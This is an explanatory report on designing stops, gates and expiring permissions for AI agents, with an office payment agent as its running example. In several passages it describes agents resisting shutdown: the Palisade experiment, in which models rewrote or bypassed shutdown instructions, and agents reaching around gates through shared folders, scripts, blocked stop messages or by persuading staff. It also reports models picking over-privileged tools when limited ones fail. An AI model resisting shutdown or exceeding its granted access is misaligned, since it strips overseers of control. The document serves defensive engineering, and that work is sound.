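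A category 0 stop cuts the machine's power immediately. Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that a robot arm may then leave its programmed path, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. The company uses this stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety controls are faulty. A machine may keep moving after it loses power, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* tells people to stay out of the area while it coasts down.

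In a category 1 stop, the power stays on until the machine comes to a controlled halt, and then goes off. The robot arm keeps to its path as it slows. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards. According to *Stop Category*, by the industrial sensor maker wenglor, category 2 is for changing operating modes and may not be used to shut a machine down when there is danger.

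These categories suggest three ways to stop an agent:

- **Category 0:** End the harness's process and cancel all its keys at once. Any half-finished work stays half-finished.
- **Category 1:** Stop calling the model, let the harness run a short closing sequence, then cancel the keys and end the process.
- **Category 2:** Stop calling the model, but keep the process, its memory and its keys so that a person can resume the work.

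The analogy needs one change because an agent, unlike a robot arm, might use the shutdown time to resist. The arm's motors can safely take part in a category 1 stop, but an agent's model should immediately lose its power to act, while the harness keeps just enough access to finish closing down.

The rule against using category 2 in danger carries over well to AI agents. A paused agent's keys still work, and one mistaken click on "resume" would restart it. Pausing suits an agent that is waiting for the bookkeeper to approve an invoice, but it would be a poor response to signs that an attacker has taken over the agent. If the harness itself may have been compromised, the firm can't trust it to run a closing sequence, so only category 0 is left.

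### Between running and off

A software agent can also be put into states between running and shut down that most machines lack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing agents, which advises developers to provide ways to slow, pause, isolate and terminate an agent. The companion report cites IBM's "containment ladder", which begins by limiting how often an agent can use its tools and ends with a kill switch that allows no recovery.

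One useful step on such a ladder is read-only access. The office agent could still look up orders and answer the bookkeeper's questions about what it had done, but it couldn't pay anyone or change a record. This is safe only if reading has no outside effect. An agent that can open any web page can send information out by putting it in the address it requests, so this step would have to remove web access too.

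Another possibility is to roll back what the agent has done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes three kinds of rollback: restoring the agent's memory, repairing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. Rollback was the rarest capability in the systems surveyed, and the third kind was rarer still. Yet the third kind matters most after a harmful action, because restoring an agent's memory doesn't recover money it has sent.

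Each action has a commit point, after which the tool that performs it can no longer withdraw it. The firm can cancel a payment until the bank releases it. After that, the firm can only take a second action to make up for the first, which engineers call compensation. The best-known method, the saga pattern, dates from a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. The pattern divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with another that compensates for it. If the job fails partway, the program runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

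Compensation is often incomplete. The office agent's harness can change an order from "paid" back to "unpaid", but it can only request a refund from the supplier, who may refuse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes classifying each action in advance as fully compensable, partly compensable or not compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. It also warns that compensation becomes harder when several agents work at once. If a second agent has already ordered goods based on the first agent's record, correcting the record won't cancel the order.

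Who writes the compensating steps also matters. *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, that relies on a language model to generate them when it plans the work. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) instead adds a layer to the agent's framework that uses predefined pairs of actions and compensations, partly because planning with a language model is expensive and prone to invented facts. Predefined pairs are also preferable when an agent may resist control, because an agent that writes its own undo instructions could leave its most important changes in place. It also helps to work out the recovery steps before an action takes place, as POLAR does, so that a person can inspect them before approving the action.

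### A backup that takes over in time

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, in which a separate mechanism checks a system's commands as it runs and overrides the unsafe ones.

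The most common form is the Simplex architecture. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it, the design has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. In the version that looks ahead, they work together as follows:

1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
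2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to. It then simulates the safe controller taking over from there.
3. If the safe controller could reach a known safe state without breaking any limit on the way, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If it couldn't, the monitor discards the command and the safe controller takes over.

The guarantee holds because the system starts in a state from which the safe controller can rescue it, and the monitor allows only commands that lead to another such state. A rescue is therefore always possible, whatever the main controller proposes. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the safety mechanism doesn't get harder as the main controller becomes more complex. This makes the design attractive when the main controller is a large neural network.

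The guarantee holds only if the monitor's predictions, its sensors and the safe controller are all good enough. Designers traditionally prove in advance that the safe controller works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

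The safe state in these designs is often not "off". A car can brake to a standstill, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its safe state might be circling at a safe height. A spacecraft might move to an orbit that keeps it clear of others. Related designs change each unsafe command as little as possible instead of handing over control. Researchers often call such a mechanism a shield when they use it while an agent is learning by trial and error.

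Designers also have to decide whether the main controller can get control back after the safe controller takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in the traditional Simplex design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently. The paper's own version retrains the neural controller and can then return control to it. For an agent that may be resisting, the traditional rule is safer. If control returned automatically whenever things looked normal, the agent could get it back by behaving well for a while.

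The idea is harder to apply to office software than to aircraft. A monitor can use physics to predict where an aircraft will be in five seconds, but there are no equations for predicting how a supplier will respond to an email. The method suits actions with clear rules and few possible outcomes, such as payments and database changes. It helps little against an agent that does harm by persuading people.

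### Stopping distance

The monitor has to act while there is still room to stop. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

For a vehicle moving at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a steady deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

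Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 m/s, takes 0.5 seconds to react and then slows by 1 m/s every second. It travels 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre before it starts to brake and 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres while braking, so it needs 3 metres to stop. If the monitor waits until the robot is 2 metres from a person before triggering the stop, the robot will hit them even though every part works correctly. At 4 m/s the robot needs 2 + 8 = 10 metres, so doubling the speed more than triples the stopping distance.

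Software has no momentum, but it has an equivalent of the stopping distance: the number of actions that pass their commit point before a stop takes effect. Suppose that the office agent starts sending wrong payments at a rate of *r* a minute, and that the stop takes effect *t* minutes after the first one. The bank holds each payment for *h* minutes, and the stop cancels every payment it is still holding. The number of payments that the firm can no longer cancel is then

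*n* = *r*(*t* − *h*), or zero if *h* is at least as long as *t*

If the agent makes six payments a minute and stopping it takes ten minutes, the firm loses control of 60 payments without a hold, or £300,000 at £5,000 each. An eight-minute hold on each payment reduces this to 12 payments, or £60,000, and a ten-minute hold reduces it to zero.

The delay *t* includes the time it takes someone to notice. The bookkeeper looks in only a few times a day, so *t* could easily be three hours, and an eight-minute hold would stop only 48 of the 1,080 payments. The firm could hold payments until the next morning, which would do little harm because most invoices can wait a day. It could also limit the agent to a few payments an hour, or add an automatic alarm to shorten *t*.

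Perez suggests that the law could require such delays for some actions, by holding transfers before settlement, keeping deleted files recoverable or making messages wait for release. He would restrict the requirement to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous. In one of his scenarios, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. A long hold would work badly there because prices move in the meantime. A limit on the agent's hourly sales would probably be better.

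### Closing down the office agent

The right safe state for the office agent depends on what it was doing when it was stopped. The table applies to a firm that no longer trusts the agent and prefers a late payment to a wrong one.

| Condition at the moment of the stop | Safe state |
|---|---|
| The model is reading an invoice | The invoice stays in the mailbox, unpaid |
| The model has requested a payment, but the harness hasn't sent it | The harness discards the request |
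| The bank is holding the payment | The harness cancels the payment and records the cancellation |
| The harness has sent the payment, but the bank hasn't replied | The database lists the payment as "outcome unknown", and nobody sends it again until the bank confirms what happened |
| The bank has paid, but the database doesn't show it | The harness records the payment and marks it for review |
| A database change is half-finished | The database undoes the incomplete change, and the harness then records any payment that went through |
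| The database is up to date, but the supplier has had no email | The email stays unsent, and the supplier goes on a list for the bookkeeper |

The missing reply is the hardest case. If the harness assumes the payment failed and sends it again, the supplier may be paid twice, but if it assumes the payment succeeded, the supplier may receive nothing. Waiting doesn't show that the payment failed, because a delayed request may still be on its way. The method in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) never treats an action with an unknown outcome as complete merely because time has passed. The bookkeeper needs evidence of the outcome, such as a bank statement showing the payment or confirmation that the bank has rejected it and won't process it later.

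A closing sequence for this agent could have five steps:

1. The harness stops calling the model and discards its outstanding requests.
2. It cancels the agent's payment key and email access. It keeps a separate closing key that can check and cancel payments but can't make them.
3. It ends any other agents or scheduled tasks that the agent has started.
4. It brings each unfinished invoice to the state in the table, then saves the logs and a list of open questions where the agent can't alter them.
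5. It cancels the closing key and its access to the database, and ends its own process.

A separate timer should cut everything off if the closing sequence hasn't finished within, say, a minute. The cutoff turns a category 1 stop into a category 0 stop, and the bookkeeper has to sort out whatever was left unfinished. Without the timer, a fault in the sequence could keep the harness running indefinitely.

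The agent knows what it was doing and could handle situations that the designers never imagined, but it can tidy up only if it has notice of the stop, time to act and working tools, which it would also need to resist. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) illustrates the danger with the Palisade experiment, in which some models that knew a shutdown was coming rewrote or bypassed the instructions that would have caused it. An agent under an attacker's control could use its last minute to make one more payment. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that a powerful AI should shut down quickly and gracefully without influencing the world much. A short list of steps written in advance fits that description better than an open-ended request to finish up.

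Like the permissions file, the closing sequence has to be somewhere the agent can't edit it. The harness should also use the bank and the database, not the agent's own notes, to find out which payments went through.

A fixed sequence will still miss some cases, but with invoices the result is usually a delay and some work for the bookkeeper. An agent that controlled a hospital's oxygen supply couldn't shut down this way, because the oxygen has to keep flowing. Its safe state would need a simple backup controller that could run the supply alone until staff took over, and the hospital would have to check that the backup worked before starting the agent.

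## Putting tool access behind a gate the agent cannot alter

A closing sequence works only if none of the agent's actions take effect after someone orders a stop. Widely used agent software often lets such actions through even when the agent isn't resisting. The remedy is a gate, a separate program that must approve each action before it takes effect. A gate can also work against an agent that resists, if the agent can't alter or bypass it.

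### Approval pauses that let actions through

Developers often build an agent on a framework, a ready-made harness with controls for pausing a run until a person approves, cancelling it, or ending it at a deadline. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these controls in six open-source frameworks. No framework formally promises what the controls will do, but Khan argues that their names and documentation lead people to expect four things:

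1. Between a request for approval and the decision, none of the run's consequential actions takes place.
2. An action that a person has rejected never takes place.
3. When a run resumes, no action happens twice.
4. After a cancellation or timeout, no further action takes effect.

An action counts as taken once it passes its commit point. Khan's tests were small programs that used no AI model, so the results reflect only the frameworks.

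| Framework | Acted during an approval pause | Repeated an action on resuming | Acted after cancellation | Acted after a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before actions | Not tested | Yes | Yes, and reported the timeout only afterwards |

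All five frameworks that ask for approval before an action let other actions complete during the pause. This happens because they run several actions side by side and pause only the one awaiting approval. The five represent four independent designs, since LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph. Suppose the office agent tries to pay an invoice and email the supplier a confirmation in the same turn. The email goes out at once while the payment waits for the bookkeeper, so the supplier is told that the money is coming even if the bookkeeper then rejects the payment.

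Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request but didn't depend on it completed during the pause. None of the 331 independent actions in later steps completed, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval in the workflow. The failure is therefore predictable, and a bookkeeper could not react fast enough to prevent it.

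The better results in the table show that frameworks can avoid some of these failures. The three that didn't repeat actions save finished work and reuse it when the run resumes. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow a deadline on a tool it can't interrupt. In the five Python frameworks, cancellation depended on how the tool ran. Three cleanly cancelled tools written to be interruptible, but all five let an action through when the tool ran on a separate thread, which the framework can't interrupt. Someone pressing "cancel" couldn't tell which kind of tool was running.

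How often an approval pause fails in practice depends on how often models request such actions together. Khan ran four models in LangGraph on three tasks likely to prompt such requests. An action went through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Out of 300 runs each, the counts were 133 for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3 70B, 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for DeepSeek's model. Whenever a model requested the actions together, LangGraph let one through.

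Khan chose those tasks to provoke the problem, and it was much rarer in tasks he hadn't designed. On an existing customer-service benchmark, τ-bench, GPT-4o and Claude made 71 sets of requests that included a consequential action. None of these sets also included a harmless lookup, the pairing Khan had been measuring. GPT-4o put two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 sets, and Claude never did. Khan concludes that the gap is mostly latent in everyday use. But it stays latent only because of the models' habits, which depend on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent consequential steps, such as releasing software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. These models are well behind the best current ones, so the rates are a poor guide to today's agents.

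According to Khan, a framework that runs actions in parallel can make every consequential action wait for approval, let some proceed without it, or submit each one to a check outside the framework's own schedule. Building that check into the framework might be enough for ordinary faults. But if the agent may be able to edit its harness, the check has to be outside the harness.

### A payment's route through the gate

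Khan built such a check, called SoundGate, which runs as a separate program. If the office agent used it, a payment would go through these steps:

1. The model asks to pay invoice 417. The harness sends the gate a request that identifies the run and the action, and states whether the action needs approval.
2. The gate refuses immediately if someone has cancelled the run or rejected this payment, or if the gate has already released it once.
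3. If the payment needs approval, the gate holds it. The agent can carry on reading other invoices in the meantime.
4. The bookkeeper approves or rejects the payment. The decision carries a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so the agent can't forge an approval.
5. If the bookkeeper approves, the gate releases the payment and the harness sends it to the bank.
6. If someone stops the run, the gate drops every request it is holding and refuses any that arrive later, including requests from threads that are still running.
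7. The gate saves each release, rejection and cancellation to disk before confirming it. After a crash, it can still recognise repeated and late requests.

If the harness can't reach the gate, it must treat the action as refused. Each action also needs a label that stays the same across retries. If the harness created a new label each time it tried to pay invoice 417, the gate wouldn't recognise the second attempt as a repeat. If two invoices shared a label, the gate would wrongly refuse the second, but that is safer than paying the same invoice twice.

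The check should happen as close as possible to the moment the action takes effect. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading order that is approved, then waits in a queue while the agent's trading limit shrinks. A check at the end of the queue would refuse the order, but a system that relied on the earlier approval would carry it out.

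SoundGate can't recall an action after releasing it. A payment released just before a stop may still reach the bank afterward, so the firm also needs the bank to hold payments for a while. A badly timed crash could also leave an invoice unpaid even though the gate had released the payment. The gate would block a second attempt, and the bookkeeper would have to ask the bank what had happened.

When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no action got through during a pause. But the harness still has to submit each request and follow the gate's decision. Khan designed the gate for honest operators with unreliable frameworks, and it does not cover harness code that deliberately skips it. The firm can close this gap by moving the bank key from the harness to the gate and having the gate send the payments, so that a harness that skipped the gate could not pay. For payments,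 the trusted base would then include the gate instead of the harness.

### Four requirements for a gate that faces opposition

Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, begin with an agent that may work against its controls. They set four requirements for a gate:

- **A separate process.** The agent can't change the gate's code, settings or stored data. Many safety checks are libraries loaded into the agent's own program, where other code can replace them.
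- **The only path to the action.** It isn't enough for the agent to be supposed to ask permission. The deployment must offer no other way to act.
- **Fail-closed behaviour at two levels.** The system denies a request if the gate is unreachable or gives an error, an unreadable reply or an invalid signature. The agent as a whole won't start without the gate, and it stops taking consequential actions if the gate goes down.
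- **Signed records held elsewhere.** Every allowed action leaves a log entry that outsiders can check. The log also needs a signature from a key that the gate doesn't hold, so an attacker who takes over the gate can't produce a convincing false history.

Dobrin and Chmiel work for ARYA Labs, which makes the Unfireable Safety Kernel, so their claim that no other released system meets all four requirements deserves some caution. The requirements themselves are sound and, as they acknowledge, come from established security practice.

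In Dobrin and Chmiel's design, the safety kernel is a separate program behind four checkpoints: the web server, the application, the point where each tool runs, and the software that contacts the kernel. Each checkpoint can refuse an action. Developers can't build the system with a checkpoint missing, and a background program looks for allowed actions that skipped a checkpoint. Developers fix the kernel's interface when they compile it, so an agent can't use it to register a new tool. Permissions that have to change during operation go through a restricted service alongside the kernel. Dobrin and Chmiel assume that the agent can't tamper with that service's settings or read the operator's signing key.

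The system-level rule works like the train's air brake. The software that starts and supervises programs ties the agent to the kernel, so an agent that disables the kernel also disables itself. An attacker could still cause an outage by flooding the kernel with requests, but the outage would block actions. The signed log is a weaker protection because it detects misuse only afterwards. If a dishonest operator signs a harmful policy, the kernel will enforce it.

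The only-path rule is the hardest of the four requirements to meet, because a developer has to inspect the whole deployment to see whether the agent can act without going through the gate. Checking whether the gate fails closed only requires inspecting the gate.

### Complete mediation and the ways around it

Complete mediation means that every action with an outside effect passes through the gate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this by requiring a check on each tool call when it happens, instead of trusting a broad key that the agent received at the start.

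The builder of a gate can overestimate how much it covers. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, describes a gate in the core of an experimental operating system. It checks calls to tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Son first claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system went through the gate, but withdrew the claim after a later count found 59 paths, only 43 of which went through it. Of the other 16, ten needed no check, but six were real gaps, including paths for fetching data and sending messages.

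The simplest gap is a tool that nobody has connected to the gate. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. If a developer adds one to an agent and forgets the gate, the tool works normally, so nobody notices. Khan addresses this by having the operating system block every network connection except the one to the gate. The forgotten tool then fails the first time it tries to reach the outside world, and the developer finds out. This doesn't help with tools that run on the model provider's servers, which the firm has to turn off or leave to the provider's controls.

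Blocking the network also leaves the file system open. Suppose the firm's accounting program collects payment files from a shared folder every night and sends them to the bank. An agent that can write to the folder can make a payment without contacting the bank or the gate. Khan used additional operating-system controls to stop a tool from writing files, connecting to other local programs or sharing memory with them. A test tool could use all three routes without these controls and none with them. If a tool has to write files, a finer control can confine it to one working folder. The firm still needs to know which other programs act on the files the agent can write.

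A permitted tool can also do more than its name suggests. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) tested a tool that checks whether a software patch is valid but also secretly deletes a system file containing passwords. The request looks harmless and the tool returns a normal result, so a gate that checks only the tool call has no basis for refusing it. A monitor that watched for suspicious events recognised the deletion and killed the process, but only after the file was gone. AgentBouncer checks system calls, the requests that running programs make to the operating system, before they take effect. It blocked the deletion and let the rest of the task continue.

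Scripts raise the same problem, because one permitted request to run code can set off any number of actions. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) puts the whole agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with a few controlled connections to the outside. The gate sits at the edge of this machine. Tool calls, typed commands and scripts all reach it as file or network operations, so it doesn't matter how the agent produced them.

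Hempel and colleagues distinguish between confining an agent and deciding which of its actions to allow. They guarantee that no action by the agent, even a fully hostile one, has an outside effect until the gate releases it. This assumes that the machine has no other connections and that the gate and the computer running it work correctly. It also assumes that the model provider isn't helping the attacker, because the agent needs a connection to its model. Deciding which actions to allow is harder, and they don't guarantee that the gate will decide correctly. The gate relies partly on tracing where data came from, which an agent could disguise.

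Confinement is enough to stop an agent because, once someone gives the order, the gate can refuse everything from the agent without judging whether any particular action is harmful. A gate can therefore give much firmer assurance that an agent will stop than that it will behave well while running. But Hempel and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover the text of the agent's replies, so the agent could still persuade the bookkeeper to pay by hand.

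### Giving the agent less to misuse

The principle of least privilege says that a program should have only the access it needs for its job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that systems rarely achieve this, and that it is especially hard for general-purpose agents, which take on varied tasks and choose their tools as they go.

The office agent has a narrower job, so an allow-list would suit it. The list could contain five tools: read an invoice, look up an order, pay an approved supplier, mark an order as paid and send a standard confirmation. It would include no tools for running commands or opening web pages. The gate would check the payment amount and account as well as the tool's name. The firm would also have to prevent the agent from editing the supplier list, because if the agent could change a supplier's bank details, it could send an apparently legitimate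 payment to anyone.

A fixed list works less well for a coding agent. In Joos and Pradel's example, one set of hand-written rules missed the malicious patch tool and blocked seven harmless calls.

Trusting an agent to use powerful tools only when necessary would be risky. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 544 scenarios, each with three tools of limited power and three with broader powers. Every tool could do the job. Six of the models used a broader tool in more than 30% of scenarios, and the worst, Qwen3-8B, did so in 65%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 stayed below 10%.

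The problem got worse when the limited tools returned temporary faults, such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broader tool in 5 scenarios, but in 35 scenarios it turned to a broader tool after trying two limited ones. Yang and colleagues didn't test refusals by a gate, but an agent might respond to those in the same way. Removing a broader tool is safer than leaving it available as a fallback.

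*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) points out that limits enforced outside the model don't change what it would choose. Yang and colleagues substantially reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by training models to prefer limited ones. Such training is a useful addition to external limits when an agent sometimes needs broad access.

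### Delay and refused work

A gate takes time to check each action and will sometimes refuse legitimate work. The delay and the rate of wrong refusals depend mainly on the method used to check actions. The figures below come from different tasks, so they show the scale of each problem but can't be used to rank the systems.

| Gate | How it decides | Added delay | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
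| SoundGate (Khan) | Fixed rules, plus approval where required | About 1 ms per action, with instant approval | Released all 20 actions in a small test |
| KAIROS (Hempel and colleagues) | Fixed rules, then a language model for unclear cases | About 2 ms per operation, before any model decision | Agents completed 85.1% of tasks, against 82.7% without the gate |
| Governed MCP (Son) | Fixed rules and a language model | About 358 ms per model check | Blocked 9 of 64 harmless calls |
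| AgentBouncer (Joos and Pradel) | Fixed rules, then a language model for unclear cases | 47 seconds per task | 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed |

Fixed rules are fast but miss harmful actions that their writers didn't foresee. Son's gate missed 7 of 37 dangerous calls with its language model and 27 without it. Joos and Pradel's gate still let 11% of attacks succeed, down from 99%. A language model is useful for catching bad actions during normal work, but a stop order should take effect through fixed rules alone, so that a mistaken or manipulated model can't override it.

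Holding uncertain actions can avoid many unnecessary refusals. In one of Hempel and colleagues' examples, an agent setting up a software project follows online instructions to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever someone saves a new version. Many projects use hooks legitimately, so refusing them all would disrupt ordinary work. KAIROS makes the change in a temporary copy and lets the agent continue. When the hook runs, it tries to send out a private key. The gate blocks this, and KAIROS discards the hook. In the main benchmark, agents completed 85.1% of legitimate tasks when KAIROS held uncertain actions, compared with 42.7% when the gate refused everything its rules couldn't approve. The rate of successful attacks was about the same either way.

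KAIROS can't hold everything like this. If the agent needs a real reply before it can continue, such as the contents of a web page, the gate has to decide before sending the request.

Human approval usually takes far longer than any automatic check. If the bookkeeper had to approve every payment, invoices could sit for hours, and she might start approving them without reading them. The firm could require her approval only for new suppliers and large amounts. Khan also tested a timer that rejects a held request if nobody decides in time, which prevents a forgotten payment from going out days later when someone clears the queue.

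A gate that fails closed also stops all the agent's work whenever it breaks down. Khan built a version of SoundGate that runs as three copies sharing the same record of decisions. When he killed the lead copy, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still blocked a repeat of an action that the first had released. The office firm could probably do without the extra copies, since a broken gate would only make its payments late.

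## Permissions that expire unless renewed

A gate can refuse everything after a stop order only if the order reaches it. The bookkeeper's connection may be down, the program that sends the order may have crashed, or the agent may have blocked the message. A lease avoids this problem because it ends at a set time unless someone renews it, so the agent stops if no renewal arrives. The gate needs only an expiry time and a clock to enforce this.

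Leases also make resistance harder. An agent can defeat a stop command by keeping one message from arriving, and flooding the network might be enough to do that, but it can outlast a lease only by obtaining a valid renewal. If renewals are digitally signed, the agent needs the signing key or some influence over whoever holds it, and blocking messages only makes it stop sooner. Revocation, which withdraws a permission before it expires, is faster when the message gets through. It makes sense to use both, so that the permission still expires if the revocation message is blocked.

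### From file caches to agents

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed expiring permissions for networks in which workstations keep copies of files from a central server. The server issues a lease with each file, lasting perhaps ten seconds, and won't change the file during that time without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes or loses its connection, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change. In the paper's model of one such system, a ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies current by 90%, compared with having workstations check before every use.

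The scheme relies on each workstation to stop using its copy when the lease ends. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) also has each machine in a computing cluster time its own lease. The machine regularly sends a signed heartbeat that reports its condition, and it gets a new lease if the report is clean. It subtracts a safety margin from the lease, so it should give up the lease early. This is reasonable if trusted software keeps the time, but an agent that may resist control can't be trusted to time its own lease, so the gate or the outside service has to check the expiry.

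In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), a parent agent issues signed heartbeats, and its sub-agents must attach a recent one to every request. The service that receives the request checks the signature and compares the heartbeat's age with its own clock, without contacting the parent or any central authority. If the operator shuts the parent down, its last heartbeat soon expires, so nobody has to find the sub-agents to stop them.

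For the office agent, a lease could work as follows:

1. The bookkeeper starts the agent. A renewal program on a computer the agent can't reach signs a 90-second lease, which names the agent, its permitted tools and the exact time of expiry.
2. Every 30 seconds, the program checks that nobody has ordered a stop and sends the gate a new lease with a later expiry time. These renewals are the heartbeat.
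3. If a renewal doesn't arrive, the gate alerts the bookkeeper. The agent carries on under its existing lease.
4. When that lease expires, the gate refuses all further requests from the agent.
5. The expiry also starts the closing sequence, whose separate key has to outlive the lease.

### The longest time to stop

Suppose the bookkeeper orders a stop while the gate is unreachable, so that only expiry can stop the agent. The worst moment is just after a renewal, when the whole lease *L* remains. If the gate's clock is slow by up to *e*, the gate will accept requests for that much longer. It may then admit one last action, which takes up to *A* to reach its commit point. The longest time to stop is therefore

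*T* = *L* + *e* + *A*

With a 90-second lease, a clock error of up to 2 seconds and payments that take at most 20 seconds, *T* = 90 + 2 + 20 = 112 seconds. An agent making six payments a minute could complete about 11 more in that time.

Each number depends on an assumption. The 90 seconds must run from the moment the renewal program signs the lease, or an agent could save a renewal for later. The 2 seconds is valid only if the agent can't change the gate's clock. Only a slow clock is dangerous, because a fast one ends the lease early. In Gray and Cheriton's system, too, clock errors in one direction broke the guarantee, while errors in the other only created extra traffic. The 20 seconds is a real limit only if the bank rejects payment requests older than that. If the harness merely stops waiting after 20 seconds, a delayed request could still go through.

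The formula counts from the stop order, so it excludes the time it takes someone to notice a problem. Deochake's limit also excludes it. His limit is the maximum age of a heartbeat, plus the interval between heartbeats, plus clock error. With a maximum age of 30 seconds and a heartbeat every 10, that gives 40 seconds plus clock error, and he measured 39.2 seconds. One test with three levels of agents took 8.16 seconds against a stated limit of 8, which he still counted as a pass. Clock error or a delay in measurement might explain the excess, but anyone relying on such a limit should include both in it. His limit also covers only the time until services reject new requests, so an operator would have to add the duration of the longest action under way.

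### Short leases and accidental stops

A shorter lease stops the agent sooner but makes a network fault more likely to stop it by accident. The table's figures are for a renewal program that renews three times per lease and retries as soon as a connection returns. An outage might begin just before a renewal is due, so the agent is guaranteed to keep running only through outages shorter than the lease minus one renewal interval and the 2 seconds of possible clock error.

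| Lease | Renewal interval | Longest time to stop | Outage the agent will survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 5 seconds | 37 seconds | Up to 8 seconds |
| 90 seconds | 30 seconds | 112 seconds | Up to 58 seconds |
| 600 seconds | 200 seconds | 622 seconds | Up to 398 seconds |

Shortening the lease can't reduce the time to stop below the 22 seconds for clock error and the last action. A short lease suits the office agent, but an agent that would endanger people by stopping suddenly needs a longer lease or a backup that can take over.

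Deochake simulated a network that lost 10% of heartbeats. Services refused 1.11% of legitimate requests when the maximum heartbeat age was 10 seconds, and 0.15% when it was 30 seconds. The simulation treated each loss as independent, but a real outage can block every heartbeat for minutes. Sending heartbeats by two separate routes helps prevent these refusals without delaying a stop. Deochake also suggests a grace period, or issuing heartbeats in advance for a planned disconnection. Like a longer lease, both let sub-agents keep working after a stop until the extra time runs out.

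### Agents that start other agents

Suppose the office agent starts a sub-agent for each supplier and gives each one permission to make payments. Ending the office agent's process doesn't end the sub-agents' processes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, cites the observation that stopping an agent may require intervening on each of its sub-agents.

Deochake measured the problem with five sub-agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. After he killed their parent agent, sub-agents with ordinary one-hour access tokens made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens still had most of the hour to run. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. That is a large improvement, but 48 calls could still do a lot of damage if each one were a payment. In a larger test with 49 agents on four levels, killing the top agent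 cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

As a basic rule, a delegated permission may not outlast the permission it came from. If the office agent's lease ends at 10:01:30, no sub-agent's lease may end later. A draft protocol for agent credentials submitted to the IETF (2026), the internet standards body, includes this rule and requires each delegation to narrow what the recipient can do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise recommends passing on only the access that the subtask needs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* lets a sub-agent take an action only while every agent in its chain of delegation has unexpired permission for it.

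Without the rule that every lease must end by the time its parent's does, each level of sub-agents can add to the delay. Suppose each agent could give its sub-agents a new 90-second lease at any time. Just before its own lease expired, the office agent could issue one to a sub-agent, which could then do the same for an agent below it. With three levels of sub-agents, the last lease could end 360 seconds after the stop order. The rule keeps the wait to at most 90 seconds, however many levels there are.

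### Deciding which agents lose their permission

An agent can receive permission from more than one other agent, so delegations don't always form a tree. For example, one agent might check suppliers' addresses for both the firm's office agent and the purchasing department's agent. If the firm withdraws only the office agent's delegation, the address checker still has permission to work for purchasing.

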